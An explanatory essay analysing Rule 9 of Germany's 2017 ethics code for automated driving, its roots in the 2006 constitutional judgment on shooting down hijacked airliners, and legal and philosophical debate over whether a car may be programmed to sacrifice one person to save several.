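# Rule 9 of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving: no choosing between accident victims by age, gender or constitution

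## What Rule 9 says and who wrote it

In June 2017 a German government commission published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 9 limits how a manufacturer may program a car to choose between victims in an accident it can no longer avoid. Suppose a driverless car comes round a bend and two people are standing in its lane, too close for it to brake in time. It can avoid them only by driving onto the pavement, where it would hit a third person. This is a dilemma situation, in which every course open to the vehicle seriously harms someone. A human driver would have perhaps a second to react and would mostly act on reflex, but the car follows software that somebody wrote months or years earlier without knowing who the three people would be.

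### The commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then the federal transport minister, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in July 2016, according to *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a commentary by commission member Luetge. The commission first met on 30 September that year. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a professor of public law in Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Much of Rule 9 draws on that court's 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners. Di Fabio and Dobrindt presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) by acatech, the German engineering academy, whose president sat on the commission.

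*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report from the ministry (BMVI in German), lists 14 members. Four of them, including Di Fabio, were lawyers. Two came from philosophy and business ethics, and three from computing, engineering and technology assessment. The others were a senior manager each from Daimler and Volkswagen, the heads of the German automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations, and a Catholic auxiliary bishop, Anton Losinger. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law in Würzburg, chaired the group on "situations involving unavoidable harm", one of five into which the commission divided its work. At a hearing in January 2017 the commission also questioned outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations.

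The commission's 20 rules are advice and do not bind manufacturers by themselves. They came too late to shape the amended Road Traffic Act on automated driving, which took effect the day after their presentation, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017). Later laws did include parts of Rule 9.

### What a programmer has to settle first

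Rule 9 applies only to cases that remain after three earlier rules are applied. Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemma situations do not arise. The means it lists are keeping automated cars to roads they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, warning people at risk with signals, building "intelligent" road infrastructure, and driving defensively to spare the more vulnerable road users. In the town street example above, a car designed according to Rule 5 would have slowed down before the bend.

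When danger arises anyway, Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. The software must accept killing a dog or wrecking a shopfront if that prevents injury to a person. The commission's members had doubts about this rule because damage to property can hurt people later, for instance if the car hits a road tanker and oil spills out, or if a crash cuts power to a whole city region. No general rule can foresee all such cases. The commission still adopted Rule 7, reasoning that engineers could implement it now and that it would reduce harm in most cases, while a perfect rule could not be built.

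Rule 8 covers the remaining cases, those of one life against another. The commission declined to give a solution for them because such decisions depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave. In the English version, they therefore cannot be "clearly standardized". That suggests an industrial standard, but the German says they are not *normierbar*, meaning that nobody can lay down a norm for them in advance. The commission's reason comes from criminal law. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that the driver was not to blame. The court makes that judgment ex post, about one person in one emergency, whereas a programmer decides ex ante, for all cases at once and without the pressure of an emergency.

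This disappointed some engineers. When the commission first met, Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016) listed among the commission's aims clarifying how automated vehicles should behave in accidents, possibly with guidelines that programmers could follow. Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, remarked in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that hardly any concrete programming instructions could be drawn from the finished report, and he gave Rule 8 as his example. His point is fair for Rule 8, but Rule 9 is more definite because it mostly names things a program may not do, which can be specified without settling what it should do.

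### The two bans and the permission

The first sentence of Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, and lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution in brackets as those features. The list does not include income, nationality or criminal record. The commission probably did not mean to allow distinctions based on those, since it put the words "no selection of humans" at the top of its explanation.

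The German original, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), has *Qualifizierung nach persönlichen Merkmalen*, which is closer to "classing people by personal characteristics" than to "distinction". The later laws also refer to personal characteristics. The difference in wording matters somewhat in practice. A car that recognises a small figure at the kerb as a child and slows down early distinguishes by age without grading anyone as a better or worse person to hit. Slowing down is surely allowed under either wording, since Rule 9 applies only once an accident is unavoidable and Rule 5 calls for extra care around vulnerable people.

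Bishop Losinger had stated both bans seven months before the report appeared, in *Kein Raum ohne Ethik* (Bistum Augsburg, 2016), an interview on his diocese's website. He said that nobody may favour or disadvantage a person for personal characteristics, or weigh one person against another, and he based both bans directly on Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable. German courts weigh most constitutional rights against each other and against public interests, but not dignity, so an act that violates it stays forbidden however much good it would do. The commission treats such absolute bans as rare exceptions and cites the ban on torturing prisoners as another example.

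The second sentence reads: "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." The German word for offsetting is *Aufrechnung*, the legal term for cancelling debts that two people owe each other. Offsetting victims means treating one person's death as compensated for by the survival of others.

The third sentence contains a cautious permission: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." Such programming is usually called harm minimisation. It has to be general, and it only *may* be justifiable. The German word, *vertretbar*, describes a position that one can reasonably defend, which is weaker than calling it right. "Personal injuries" is broader than it sounds in English, because a *Personenschaden* can be a death. In its explanation, the commission ranks property damage as preferable to injury, and injury as preferable to death, and adds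 that the software may aim for the lowest possible number of people injured or killed.

The second and third sentences of Rule 9 appear to conflict in the town street example. Software with a general instruction to keep the number of victims low will steer onto the pavement, because that kills one person instead of two. The person at the bus stop then dies only because there were two people in the road, which looks very much like offsetting. If the ban forbids the swerve, the permission covers only measures that harm nobody, such as braking harder, and those needed no permission from an ethics commission. If the permission covers the swerve, it is hard to see what the ban still forbids.

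Informed readers disagree about whether cars may be programmed to reduce the number of people injured. Winner, though disappointed, noted in 2017 that the commission did at least regard such programming as permissible. A 2023 interview in TU Braunschweig's magazine gives the opposite reading of German law, that an algorithm must not consider personal characteristics or the number of people who would be harmed. The commission's own answer depends on the distinction between ex ante and ex post, and on the condition that the programming lower every road user's risk equally. The runaway train case raises the question of whether that answer works.

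### The hillside road

The fourth sentence applies to the people who put the car on the road. Those who take part in generating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". An example the commission used elsewhere in its report, in a discussion of human freedom of choice, helps show what this requires of a car.

A highly automated car is driving along a hillside, and several children are playing on the road ahead. The driver of an ordinary car could go over the cliff and die, or steer towards the children and risk killing them. In the automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine makes that choice. The commission's first concern was that the person in the car doesn't make it. The programmer might well make the ethically "correct" choice, the one most people would approve of, but an outsider would still be deciding whether the person in the car lives. If the state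 prescribed the programming, it would be making that decision. The commission thought this hard to reconcile with a humanism that puts the individual at the centre.

Di Fabio has kept to this theme in public. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) quotes a Volkswagen interview in which he said that the state must promote new technology if it leads to significantly fewer accidents, but must not force citizens to entrust themselves to it. He said people should be free to keep hold of the steering wheel. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World's First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes him naming "safety, human dignity, personal freedom of choice and data autonomy" as priorities. Both times he was speaking about the 20 rules as a whole, and he did not address Rule 9 in either remark.

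In section 1.7 of the report, the commission comes closer to saying what the car on the hillside may do. It considers whether protecting oneself comes before or after protecting others. The first part of its answer is that nobody may impose on the driver or user of a car a duty to give up their own life for others. One reason it gives is that this person's role is fixed in advance. A programmer cannot know which pedestrians a car will one day meet, but knows that a car carrying a passenger has someone inside. An instruction to go over the cliff would therefore single out the occupant from the day of sale. So self-protection does not automatically rank below the protection of others.

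By contrast, the second half prohibits those involved in the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who are not. The English version has "the fundamental principle" here, which sounds as firm as the ban on offsetting. The German sentence begins with *grundsätzlich*, which in legal German usually means "as a rule", with room for exceptions.

The two halves are reasonably consistent in a simple case. Suppose a lorry is about to hit an automated car, and the car could save its passenger by mounting the pavement and running over a pedestrian. The passenger has no duty to sacrifice themselves for anyone, but the car may not sacrifice the pedestrian to save them, so it has to stay on the road and brake. The passenger may die as a result, though the commission would presumably reply that the lorry caused the death and that no rule required it.

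The hillside example fits less well. No one may program the car to go over the cliff, and if the children count as non-involved, no one may program it to sacrifice them. One possible solution is to count only steering towards someone as a sacrifice, so that braking as hard as possible and staying in the lane would not be one, even if the car hits a child. The commission does not say this. It leaves the example unsolved, which is at least consistent with Rule 8.

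Much then depends on who counts as non-involved, which the commission does not define. One reading goes by role in traffic, so that the non-involved are people who take no part in creating the traffic risk. They would include the person at the bus stop and probably the playing children, who have set no vehicle in motion. A motorist in the next lane would be involved, so the fourth sentence would not protect that motorist. Cyclists are harder to classify, as is a robotaxi passenger, who ordered the journey but does not control the vehicle.

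*Unbeteiligte*, the German word for the non-involved, could also mean people who were not in danger until the car turned towards them. The commission draws a similar line in section 1.6 of its report, suggesting that a different decision may be called for when several lives are already under imminent threat. In the town street, both readings protect the person at the bus stop. On the hillside, the readings give different results. The children are already in the car's path, so on the second reading they are involved and the fourth sentence does not protect them.

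The English version adds to the confusion. Section 1.7 once translates *Unbeteiligter* as "innocent parties", which suggests that protection depends on blame and that a pedestrian who crosses on a red light might lose it. The German text doesn't support that reading, because German has a separate word for "innocent", *unschuldig*, and the commission used it one section earlier when writing about the passengers of a hijacked aircraft.

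## The hijacked airliner: the 2006 judgment behind the rule

The commission's report takes its example of innocent airline passengers from a judgment on the Aviation Security Act, a German anti-terrorism law. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court named the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in Frankfurt as the two events behind the Act. On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he was allowed to phone the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre while a police helicopter and two fighter jets followed him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. Once his demand was met, he landed at Frankfurt's airport and did not resist arrest.

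The Act took effect in January 2005. Its § 14(3) allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft, even one full of passengers. Pilots first had to observe the aircraft, warn it and try to turn it away. They could then force it off course or onto the ground, threaten to shoot, or fire warning shots. If all that failed, the defence minister could order them to shoot it down, but only if somebody evidently meant to use the aircraft to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. Federal President Horst Köhler signed the law despite doubts about its constitutionality, according to *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (2006), a commentary by Oliver Lepsius, a professor of public law in Bayreuth.

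Six frequent flyers challenged the provision. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), lists them as four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain. One of the six was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the German parliament. The judges heard the complaint before anyone had used the provision, because nobody could reasonably expect the six to wait until they were on board an aircraft that the air force was about to shoot down.

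Eight judges of the Federal Constitutional Court's First Senate signed the judgment. Di Fabio belonged to the court's other senate, the Second, and was not among them. The judges declared § 14(3) void on two grounds. The first was that the federation had no power to enact it. The constitution lets the armed forces help inside Germany after natural disasters and grave accidents, but in the judges' view only with the kind of equipment the police have. When a disaster affects several federal states, the whole cabinet must also decide whether to send them, but the Act would in practice have left that decision to a single minister.

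Parliament could have removed that obstacle by amending the constitution. An amendment could not have removed the second ground, a breach of the right to life together with human dignity, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law bars changes that affect dignity.

### From equal worth to the object formula

Parliament may restrict the right to life by statute, but not dignity, so the fact that § 14(3) allowed the state to kill people did not settle the case. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that because life is the basis of dignity, a statute restricting the right to life must also respect dignity. It held that every life is equally valuable, whatever the person's circumstances or physical and mental state, and that everyone has dignity regardless of characteristics, achievements, social status or how long they are likely to live. These criteria are close to the list in the first sentence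 of Rule 9, so the judgment supports the ban on personal characteristics as well as the ban on offsetting.

The judges next turned to the object formula, which dates from the 1950s and says that the state violates a person's dignity if it treats the person as a mere object. Lepsius quotes a fuller version from an earlier decision, which adds that each person must always be an end in himself. Taken literally, the formula would forbid a great deal, since states constantly make decisions about people without asking them. The judges therefore limited it to treatment that fundamentally calls into question a person's standing as a subject with rights, and said courts must assess this case by case.

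Passengers on a hijacked plane cannot escape or control what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects. The judges held that the state does the same if it shoots the plane down, because the passengers "are killed as a means to save others" and the state alone decides whether they live.

The word "means" is questionable here, because the passengers' deaths save nobody. A missile would protect the people on the ground just as well if the cabin were empty. The judgment's stronger argument is that the state disposes of the lives of people who did nothing to cause the danger and cannot escape it. It also applies more easily to roads. The person at the bus stop in the town street example is not a means to anything either, but a program that steers at them disposes of their life in much the same way.

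The judges also counted uncertainty against the law. A pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, had told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain guesswork until the end. An organisation of cabin crew added that the situation on board can change within seconds, while word of it reaches the minister slowly and with errors, so the minister would be acting on suspicion. Lepsius, who called the statute a rather symbolic act, pointed out that raising the alarm takes about 15 minutes and reaching the aircraft another 15, while a plane can cross Germany in an hour.

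### Five defences

Some defenders of the law had argued that anyone who boards a plane consents to the air force shooting it down if hijackers take control. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".

The judges held that life and dignity have the same protection however little time a person has left. They therefore rejected the argument that shooting down the plane would take only minutes from passengers who were doomed anyway. They added that usually nobody can be sure the passengers are doomed. Of the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001, one crashed south-east of Pittsburgh, possibly because passengers had intervened.

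A third argument was that the people on board were part of the weapon and had to accept the consequences. The judges considered this the plainest case of what the object formula forbids, because it treats human beings as part of a thing.

The fourth defence was that people have a duty to give up their lives when the community cannot otherwise survive. The judges left open whether such a duty exists. At most, it could apply to attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order, but the Act dealt with other situations, including crashes caused by ordinary criminals or mentally unstable people. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving later ruled out such a duty, even where nothing else would save others.

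The most serious defence, which Otto Schily, then interior minister, had also put forward, was that the state must protect the people on the ground. The judges agreed, but held that the state may use only constitutional means and generally has a wide choice of them. The passengers have a claim to protection too. If the state shot the plane down, it would deny them that protection and also kill them itself. The judges thus ranked the duty not to kill above the duty to rescue.

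These answers apply only to innocent people on board. The state may shoot down an unmanned aircraft, or one that carries only the attackers. The judges reasoned that this does not treat attackers as mere objects, because the state is holding them to the consequences of their own choice, and they can avert the shot at any time by giving up their plan. Rule 9 makes a related distinction when it protects non-involved parties from those who create the risk. But a passenger in an automated car has attacked nobody, so this part of the judgment gives no reason to sacrifice them.

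The judges limited the ruling to situations outside war. They also left open how criminal law would treat someone who ordered the shooting down of an airliner anyway. Rule 8 also treats this kind of after-the-fact judgment as a separate question.

### What later decisions changed

The first ground has since lost most of its force. The Second Senate wanted to depart from the First Senate's view of the army's powers, so in July 2012 both senates decided the matter together. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that the federation could pass such provisions under its power over air transport. It also held that the constitution allows military weapons in a disaster, but only as a last resort and under narrow conditions. The court kept the rule that the whole cabinet must decide.

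Nobody had referred the dignity holding to the joint court. Justice Gaier, who had signed the 2006 judgment, dissented on the question of weapons and wrote that the joint court's decision changed nothing for airliners with passengers and crew on board. Parliament still could not authorize shooting them down, he said. This was one judge's opinion, but nothing in the majority's reasons contradicts it.

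The Second Senate finished the case in March 2013. It struck down the defence minister's emergency power to deploy the forces without the cabinet and upheld the other provisions under review, according to the court's press release *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013). It did not re-examine § 14(3), which had been void since 2006, so the dignity holding remains intact and is now the main obstacle to a new law of the same kind.

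### What the commission took from the judgment

Section 1.6 of the commission's report cites the judgment for the principle that nobody may sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because doing so degrades them to instruments. The commission concedes that this position is controversial in both constitutional law and ethics, but says lawmakers should observe it. It treats programming a car in advance to limit injuries as a different case, chiefly because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. The commission therefore relies on the judgment to support the second sentence of Rule 9, but has to show that it does not apply to the third.

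One passage in section 1.6 is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The commission finds it reasonable, when lives are already under imminent threat, to choose the course in which the fewest people die. In the airliner case, everyone on board and everyone in the target building is already under threat, so this reasoning would favour shooting the plane down. The commission admits that it did not reach full agreement on this question.

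The commission cites Josef Isensee, a prominent constitutional lawyer and probably the judgment's harshest critic, on the legal controversy. He wrote that the judgment looks like a triumph of absolute dignity but is a capitulation, because the judges considered only the dignity of the people on the plane and ignored the people below. In his view they granted the hostage-takers safe conduct and forced the state to stand idle, although a state exists above all to keep its citizens safe. He also defended the argument that the hijackers have made the passengers part of the weapon, since doing so by force does not make the plane less dangerous. He returned to the subject in *Leben gegen Leben* ("life against life", 2007).

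His point about the weapon does not address the dispute. Everyone agreed that the plane was dangerous, and the question was whom the state may kill to stop it. His argument about the people on the ground is stronger. Article 1 obliges the state both to respect dignity and to protect it, and the judges gave priority to respect without much argument. They said that the state may protect people only by constitutional means, but this assumes that shooting down the plane is unconstitutional, which was the question they had to decide.

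Lepsius welcomed most of the judgment, including its refusal to let collective security override individual rights, but he had reservations about its method. The judges could have stopped after the first ground, and he thought they had decided more than they needed to and bowed to public expectations. When a court relies on dignity, parliament can no longer decide the matter, so he would keep that argument as a last resort. If the judges had stopped at the first ground, the 2012 decision would have removed most of the obstacles to a new shoot-down provision.

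### How far an airliner resembles a car

The judgment is relevant to cars because the state regulates them, even though private companies write their software. Fundamental rights bind the state, and under § 14(3) a minister would have given the order. Rule 3 of the commission makes the state responsible for licensing and monitoring automated driving systems, and the judges held that parliament may neither authorise the killing of uninvolved people nor classify it as lawful. A law that required cars to steer at the smaller group would come close to § 14(3). If the law is silent and the manufacturer chooses, the state is bound mainly by its duty to protect life, and the judges allow it far more latitude in fulfilling that duty.

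In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Lando Kirchmair (2023) considers the airliner a misleading model. Shooting down a plane means killing particular people deliberately and with near certainty. A car's software compares the chances of a collision on each possible path, usually without knowing who would survive. He argues that it often offsets probabilities of avoiding harm rather than lives. He also thinks it matters whether a state is giving in to the logic of terrorism or regulating daily traffic, where some accidents will always happen.

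Kirchmair cites as a precedent the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on the gas that Russian forces used to end the hostage-taking in Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre. The court held that using the gas did not violate the hostages' right to life because they had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. A car swerving onto the pavement, by contrast, does not help the person standing there.

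The best reply to Kirchmair starts from the 2006 judgment, where uncertainty made the law worse. He is right that steering at someone is less grave if that person may well survive. But the software may also be wrong about the need to swerve. If it mistakes a shadow for two pedestrians and the car hits a real one to spare them, that is the kind of mistake the pilots' association feared from the defence minister. The judges annulled § 14(3) even though parliament had written it in advance as a general rule for unknown people, and a car's program is also a rule of that kind.

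Lepsius's reading of the judgment strengthens this reply. He thought § 14(3) failed because it treated people as objects, and that the judges hardly needed to rely on the right to life. If so, giving people a better chance of survival reduces the harm but still treats them as objects. Kirchmair's conclusion also goes further than his argument supports. He suggests that the state's duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when the deaths in the smaller one are almost certain, but his appeal to probabilities doesn't support that.

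Another difference between the two cases favours swerving. If the air force does not shoot, the hijackers kill the people on the ground, whereas if the car stays in its lane, the car itself kills the two people in the road, running software that its manufacturer wrote and the state approved. The judges could rank not killing above rescuing because the state could refrain from killing, but a programmer whose car cannot stop in time does not have that option.

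## The runaway train: may one person be sacrificed for several?

In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a railway official facing a similar choice. A goods wagon has broken loose on a steep mountain line and is rolling towards a small station, where it will hit a passenger train and kill many people. At the last moment the official switches the points and sends the wagon onto the only siding, where workers are unloading another wagon. As he expected, it kills three of them.

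The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving cites Welzel's article and says lawyers already know such cases as the "trolley problem". But the trolley problem is a puzzle in philosophy, and Welzel was asking a different question.

### Whether to punish the official

Welzel thought a court should not punish the official. According to von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("death by algorithm"), he was in effect arguing for the acquittal of real defendants, doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme. After the war they said they had selected some patients for death to save many others.

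Josef Kohler had already put a motorist in this position in 1915. His driver can no longer stop but can still steer, and the people ahead, to the left and to the right cannot get out of the way. Kohler wrote that a court certainly may not punish the driver for steering into A and killing him if holding his course would have killed B or C. The case of the switched railway points also predates 1951. Hilgendorf (2017), in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, found it in a 1926 book on emergencies in criminal law.

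Under German criminal law, courts decide first whether an act was unlawful and then whether the person who did it is to blame, so someone can act unlawfully and still go unpunished. Under § 34 of the Criminal Code, an emergency makes an act lawful only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. On the prevailing view, many lives do not outweigh one, so the official acts unlawfully. § 35 excuses people who act to save themselves or someone close to them, so it would cover the official only if, for example, his son were on the train. Judges and scholars have developed an excuse outside the code for other tragic cases.

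Lawyers disagree about whether this excuse covers the official. Jan Joerden, another contributor to Hilgendorf's volume, believes that most of his colleagues would excuse the official. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the majority view is probably that the excuse applies only if the people sacrificed were already in the same danger as the people saved. That would exclude the official, because the workers on the siding were not in that danger.

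Even if a court excuses the official, it matters that his act was unlawful. Joerden imagines a walker with a rifle who sees the official reach for the points. If there is no other way to stop the official, the walker may lawfully shoot him to protect the workers. This holds even though Joerden's version has 100 people on the train and five on the track.

### Why a program cannot use the excuse

Rule 8 relies on this distinction. The law may excuse a driver who kills one person to save others, because the driver was under extreme pressure and other people can understand the act. Joerden points out that a programmer at a desk cannot claim this excuse, and that the excuse would not make the program lawful anyway. A programmer can still take from criminal law its judgment that killing one person to save others is unlawful.

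Joerden thinks this determines how the car must be programmed. In his example, a car carrying five people rolls out of a garage exit in front of an automated car, which can avoid it only by driving onto the pavement and killing a child playing there. He concludes that the automated car must hold its course. He also rejects choosing at random. A doctor may draw lots when two patients need the same donor heart, because giving it to either is lawful. In the garage example only one option is lawful, and he compares a random choice there to software that decides at random whether to drive through town at 50 or 100 km/h.

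The commission was less definite. Rule 8 gives programmers no solution, but it recommends an independent public agency to collect the lessons of accidents.

### The tram driver and the bystander

The philosophical debate began with Philippa Foot's 1967 article about abortion. In one of its examples, the driver of a runaway tram can choose only between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. Steering towards the one man seems acceptable, yet killing a healthy person whose organs would save five patients seems monstrous, although the numbers are the same. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Someone who kills for organs breaks the stronger duty to fulfil the weaker one. The tram driver will kill somebody on either track, so only the duty not to harm is at stake, and he may choose the track with fewer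 people.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, replaced the driver with a bystander who can switch the points. The bystander kills nobody by doing nothing, so on Foot's account he should leave the points alone. Most of the people Thomson asked thought he was allowed to switch them. But they did not think anyone may push a fat man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. The trolley problem is how to explain why people judge these cases differently. One of Thomson's suggestions was that the bystander does something to the trolley, whereas the person who pushes the man does something to him.

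Both philosophers largely took the verdicts on their cases for granted and looked for a principle that would explain them, so a carmaker cannot simply treat their examples as instructions. Foot's distinction is still useful, because an automated car that cannot stop resembles her tram. The car will kill someone whichever way it goes, and on her account that is a reason to steer towards the smaller number of people.

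Joerden anticipated this objection. He argued that sparing the five people requires the car to act, by swerving, while sparing the child only requires it to stay off the pavement. When the lives at stake are of equal worth, German criminal law puts the duty not to kill above the duty to rescue. Joerden would therefore class driving into the five as killing by omission.

This is a reasonable description of a driver who freezes at the wheel, but it doesn't fit software well. A program calculates steering and speed continuously, so staying in the lane is as much a result of its instructions as leaving it. Von Ungern-Sternberg similarly says of the whole German debate that letting things take their course is also a decision at somebody's expense.

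### Minimising harm without offsetting

In section 1.6 of its report, the commission considers whether one person may be sacrificed to save several, and its argument changes direction twice. It first reasons that a programmer does not yet know who the victims will be, so software that minimizes deaths and injuries could be compatible with the guarantee of human dignity, provided that it reduces the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". The program would have been in the interest even of the person it later kills, since nobody could have known beforehand who that would be. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk of infection.

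The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It considers any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle wrong "without exception", and says that nobody may offset lives against each other, even in an emergency.

A passage on liability partly reconciles these two positions. A death caused by a faulty airbag remains a wrong, the commission says, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. In the same way, a program might be acceptable even though each death it causes is a wrong. Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's group on unavoidable harm, had made a similar argument shortly before. In his view, killing innocent people is always unlawful, but some wrongs are greater than others, and the law should require as few such deaths as possible.

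The airbag is a weak comparison, though. An airbag that kills someone by inflating improperly has malfunctioned, whereas a car that drives onto the pavement because its software counted two people in the road has worked as designed.

Vaccination is a better analogy. The commission probably took it from *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), an article Hevelke wrote with Nida-Rümelin, who later addressed the commission. They argue that a rule made before anyone knows who the victims will be can be in everyone's interest, and that if it is, it treats nobody merely as a means. Schuster went further in *Das Dilemma-Problem* (2016), a talk on the carmakers' point of view, saying that at the time of programming, every member of society is better off if cars favour larger groups.

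Von Ungern-Sternberg reaches a similar conclusion from constitutional law. A program that counts people does not grade their worth, because whether someone is in the larger or smaller group is a matter of chance. She treats such a program as one way for the state to fulfil its duty to protect life. Her other examples show that the law often counts victims. Courts punish killing several people more severely than killing one, doctors in a disaster try to save as many patients as they can, and the laws of war limit attacks according to the number of civilians they are likely to kill.

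Joerden replies that not knowing who the victims will be is no excuse. Someone who plants a time bomb commits murder or manslaughter even without knowing who will walk past. That is true, but a bomb lowers nobody's risk, so the example does not answer the claim that everyone gains from the rule. His objection to the vaccination comparison is stronger. Nobody designs a vaccine to pick out and kill one person under set conditions in order to save several others. The person who dies from a vaccination also received it at least partly for their own protection, while the pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing from the swerve that kills them. The pedestrian could have benefited only from the general rule, so the case for that rule depends heavily on whether it really lowered their risk.

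### A million road users

A calculation shows how this could fail. Suppose a million people use the roads, and every year there are 100 accidents in which an automated car kills five people if it holds its course and one if it swerves. Each year, 500 people die if the cars hold their course, compared with 100 if they swerve.

If chance alone decides who stands where, everyone's yearly risk of dying in such an accident falls from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The program meets the equal-risk condition, and even a selfish person would choose it.

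Now suppose that the single victim always comes from the 200,000 people who travel alone, and the groups of five always come from the other 800,000. Swerving still saves 400 lives a year, but the risks look quite different:

| Yearly deaths per 10,000 people | Car holds course | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if places are random | 5 | 1 |
| People who travel alone | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 6.25 | 0 |

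People who travel alone faced no risk from these accidents before, and the program now puts all the risk on them. They have no reason to agree to it, and the equal-risk condition fails.

Real traffic would be somewhere in between. Suppose that the 200,000 make up 10% of the people in the groups and 30% of the single victims. Swerving then lowers their risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and everyone else's from about 5.6 to about 0.9. Everyone gains, but unequally, so "in equal measure", read literally, rules out this program too. But the commission set the condition so that the program would be in everyone's interest, and for that it is enough that nobody's risk rises.

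Even this weaker condition can fail. With five lives against one, a group of people is worse off if its share of the single victims is more than five times its share of the people saved. With two against one, as in the town street example, more than twice is enough. People who often walk alone beside busy roads and seldom ride in full cars could easily exceed that, so someone would have to check accident data before approving such software.

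Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss the danger of raising the risk for particular groups and of creating bad incentives. For example, if cars spare larger groups, people have a reason to walk with others. Joerden thought their attempt to answer these questions showed how much trouble such weighing leads to. He asked why, if the aim is really to lower everyone's risk, we don't begin with lower speed limits.

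### People who are already in danger

The commission does not rule out choosing the course that kills the fewest people when several are already in imminent danger. Its members could not fully agree on this exception and recommended further study.

Hilgendorf gives the most convincing example. Three children, A, B and C, jump out in front of a car on a narrow street. The car will kill all three if it goes straight on, A and B if it steers right, and only C if it steers left. He would program it to steer left, because C would also die if the car went straight on, and steering left saves A and B. As a counterexample to the view that the number of deaths can never matter, he describes a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it.

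Hilgendorf decides differently when the single person was safe. Three badly injured people are lying in the road after a crash, and a fourth has reached the roadside and is leaning against a post. The approaching car will kill the three unless it swerves into the fourth. Hilgendorf would not allow it to swerve, because only the three were in its path and steering would redistribute the chances of survival. On this view, the car in the town street must also stay in its lane. He compares the man at the post to the man on the footbridge, but Thomson's bystander case seems closer, because the car does not need the man's body to stop it. Most people would let the bystander switch the points. Hilgendorf admits that public morality is not entirely clear here.

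It is also hard to say when people share a danger. Hilgendorf argues that a pilot who cannot prevent a crash but can choose where it happens must choose a sparsely populated area over a densely populated one. He regards the people in both areas as equally endangered while the aircraft is still far away. But a programmer is further from any victim than that pilot. If distance makes people share a danger, all road users share one when the programmer writes the code, and the exception covers every case the ban was meant to prohibit. Hilgendorf avoids this result for cars by assessing the danger when the system makes its choice, whereas the equal-risk condition applies at the time of programming. Much of the disagreement is about which of these moments matters.

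Von Ungern-Sternberg mentions a reason for holding course that applies whether or not one person may be sacrificed for several. The law could forbid automated cars to leave their lane, or at least the road, in a dilemma situation, much as rails confine a train. Accidents would become more predictable, and people on the pavement would know that no automated car would steer at them. She thinks the constitution allows such a rule but does not require it.

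### The right to life in the European Convention

Kirchmair, who considers the airliner a misleading model, also treats all road users as sharing one danger. He asks what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's method of choosing fair rules by imagining that people do not know their place in society. They would presumably choose to protect the larger group. But the worked example depends on whether people travel alone, which they would not know behind the veil. In reality, people who travel alone usually know it, and a program that raises their risk is against their interest even if they would have accepted it behind the veil.

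Kirchmair bases his legal argument on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. Article 2 forbids states to kill people deliberately, with narrow exceptions, and obliges them to take precautions against threats to life. Unlike the German constitution, the Convention does not expressly guarantee human dignity. Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 arguably neither forbids nor requires programs that protect the larger group, although the duty to protect life may favour them. He also concludes that states may have some latitude in deciding whether to allow such programs.

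He argues that a state is responsible whatever it does. If it bans such programs, it lets the larger group die when cars could have saved them. If it requires them, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. If it stays silent, manufacturers decide, and a random generator would lead to more deaths in the long run. All this may be true, but it does not show that the state is equally responsible in each case. A state that orders cars to steer at someone does more to that person than it would by failing to order that person's rescue.

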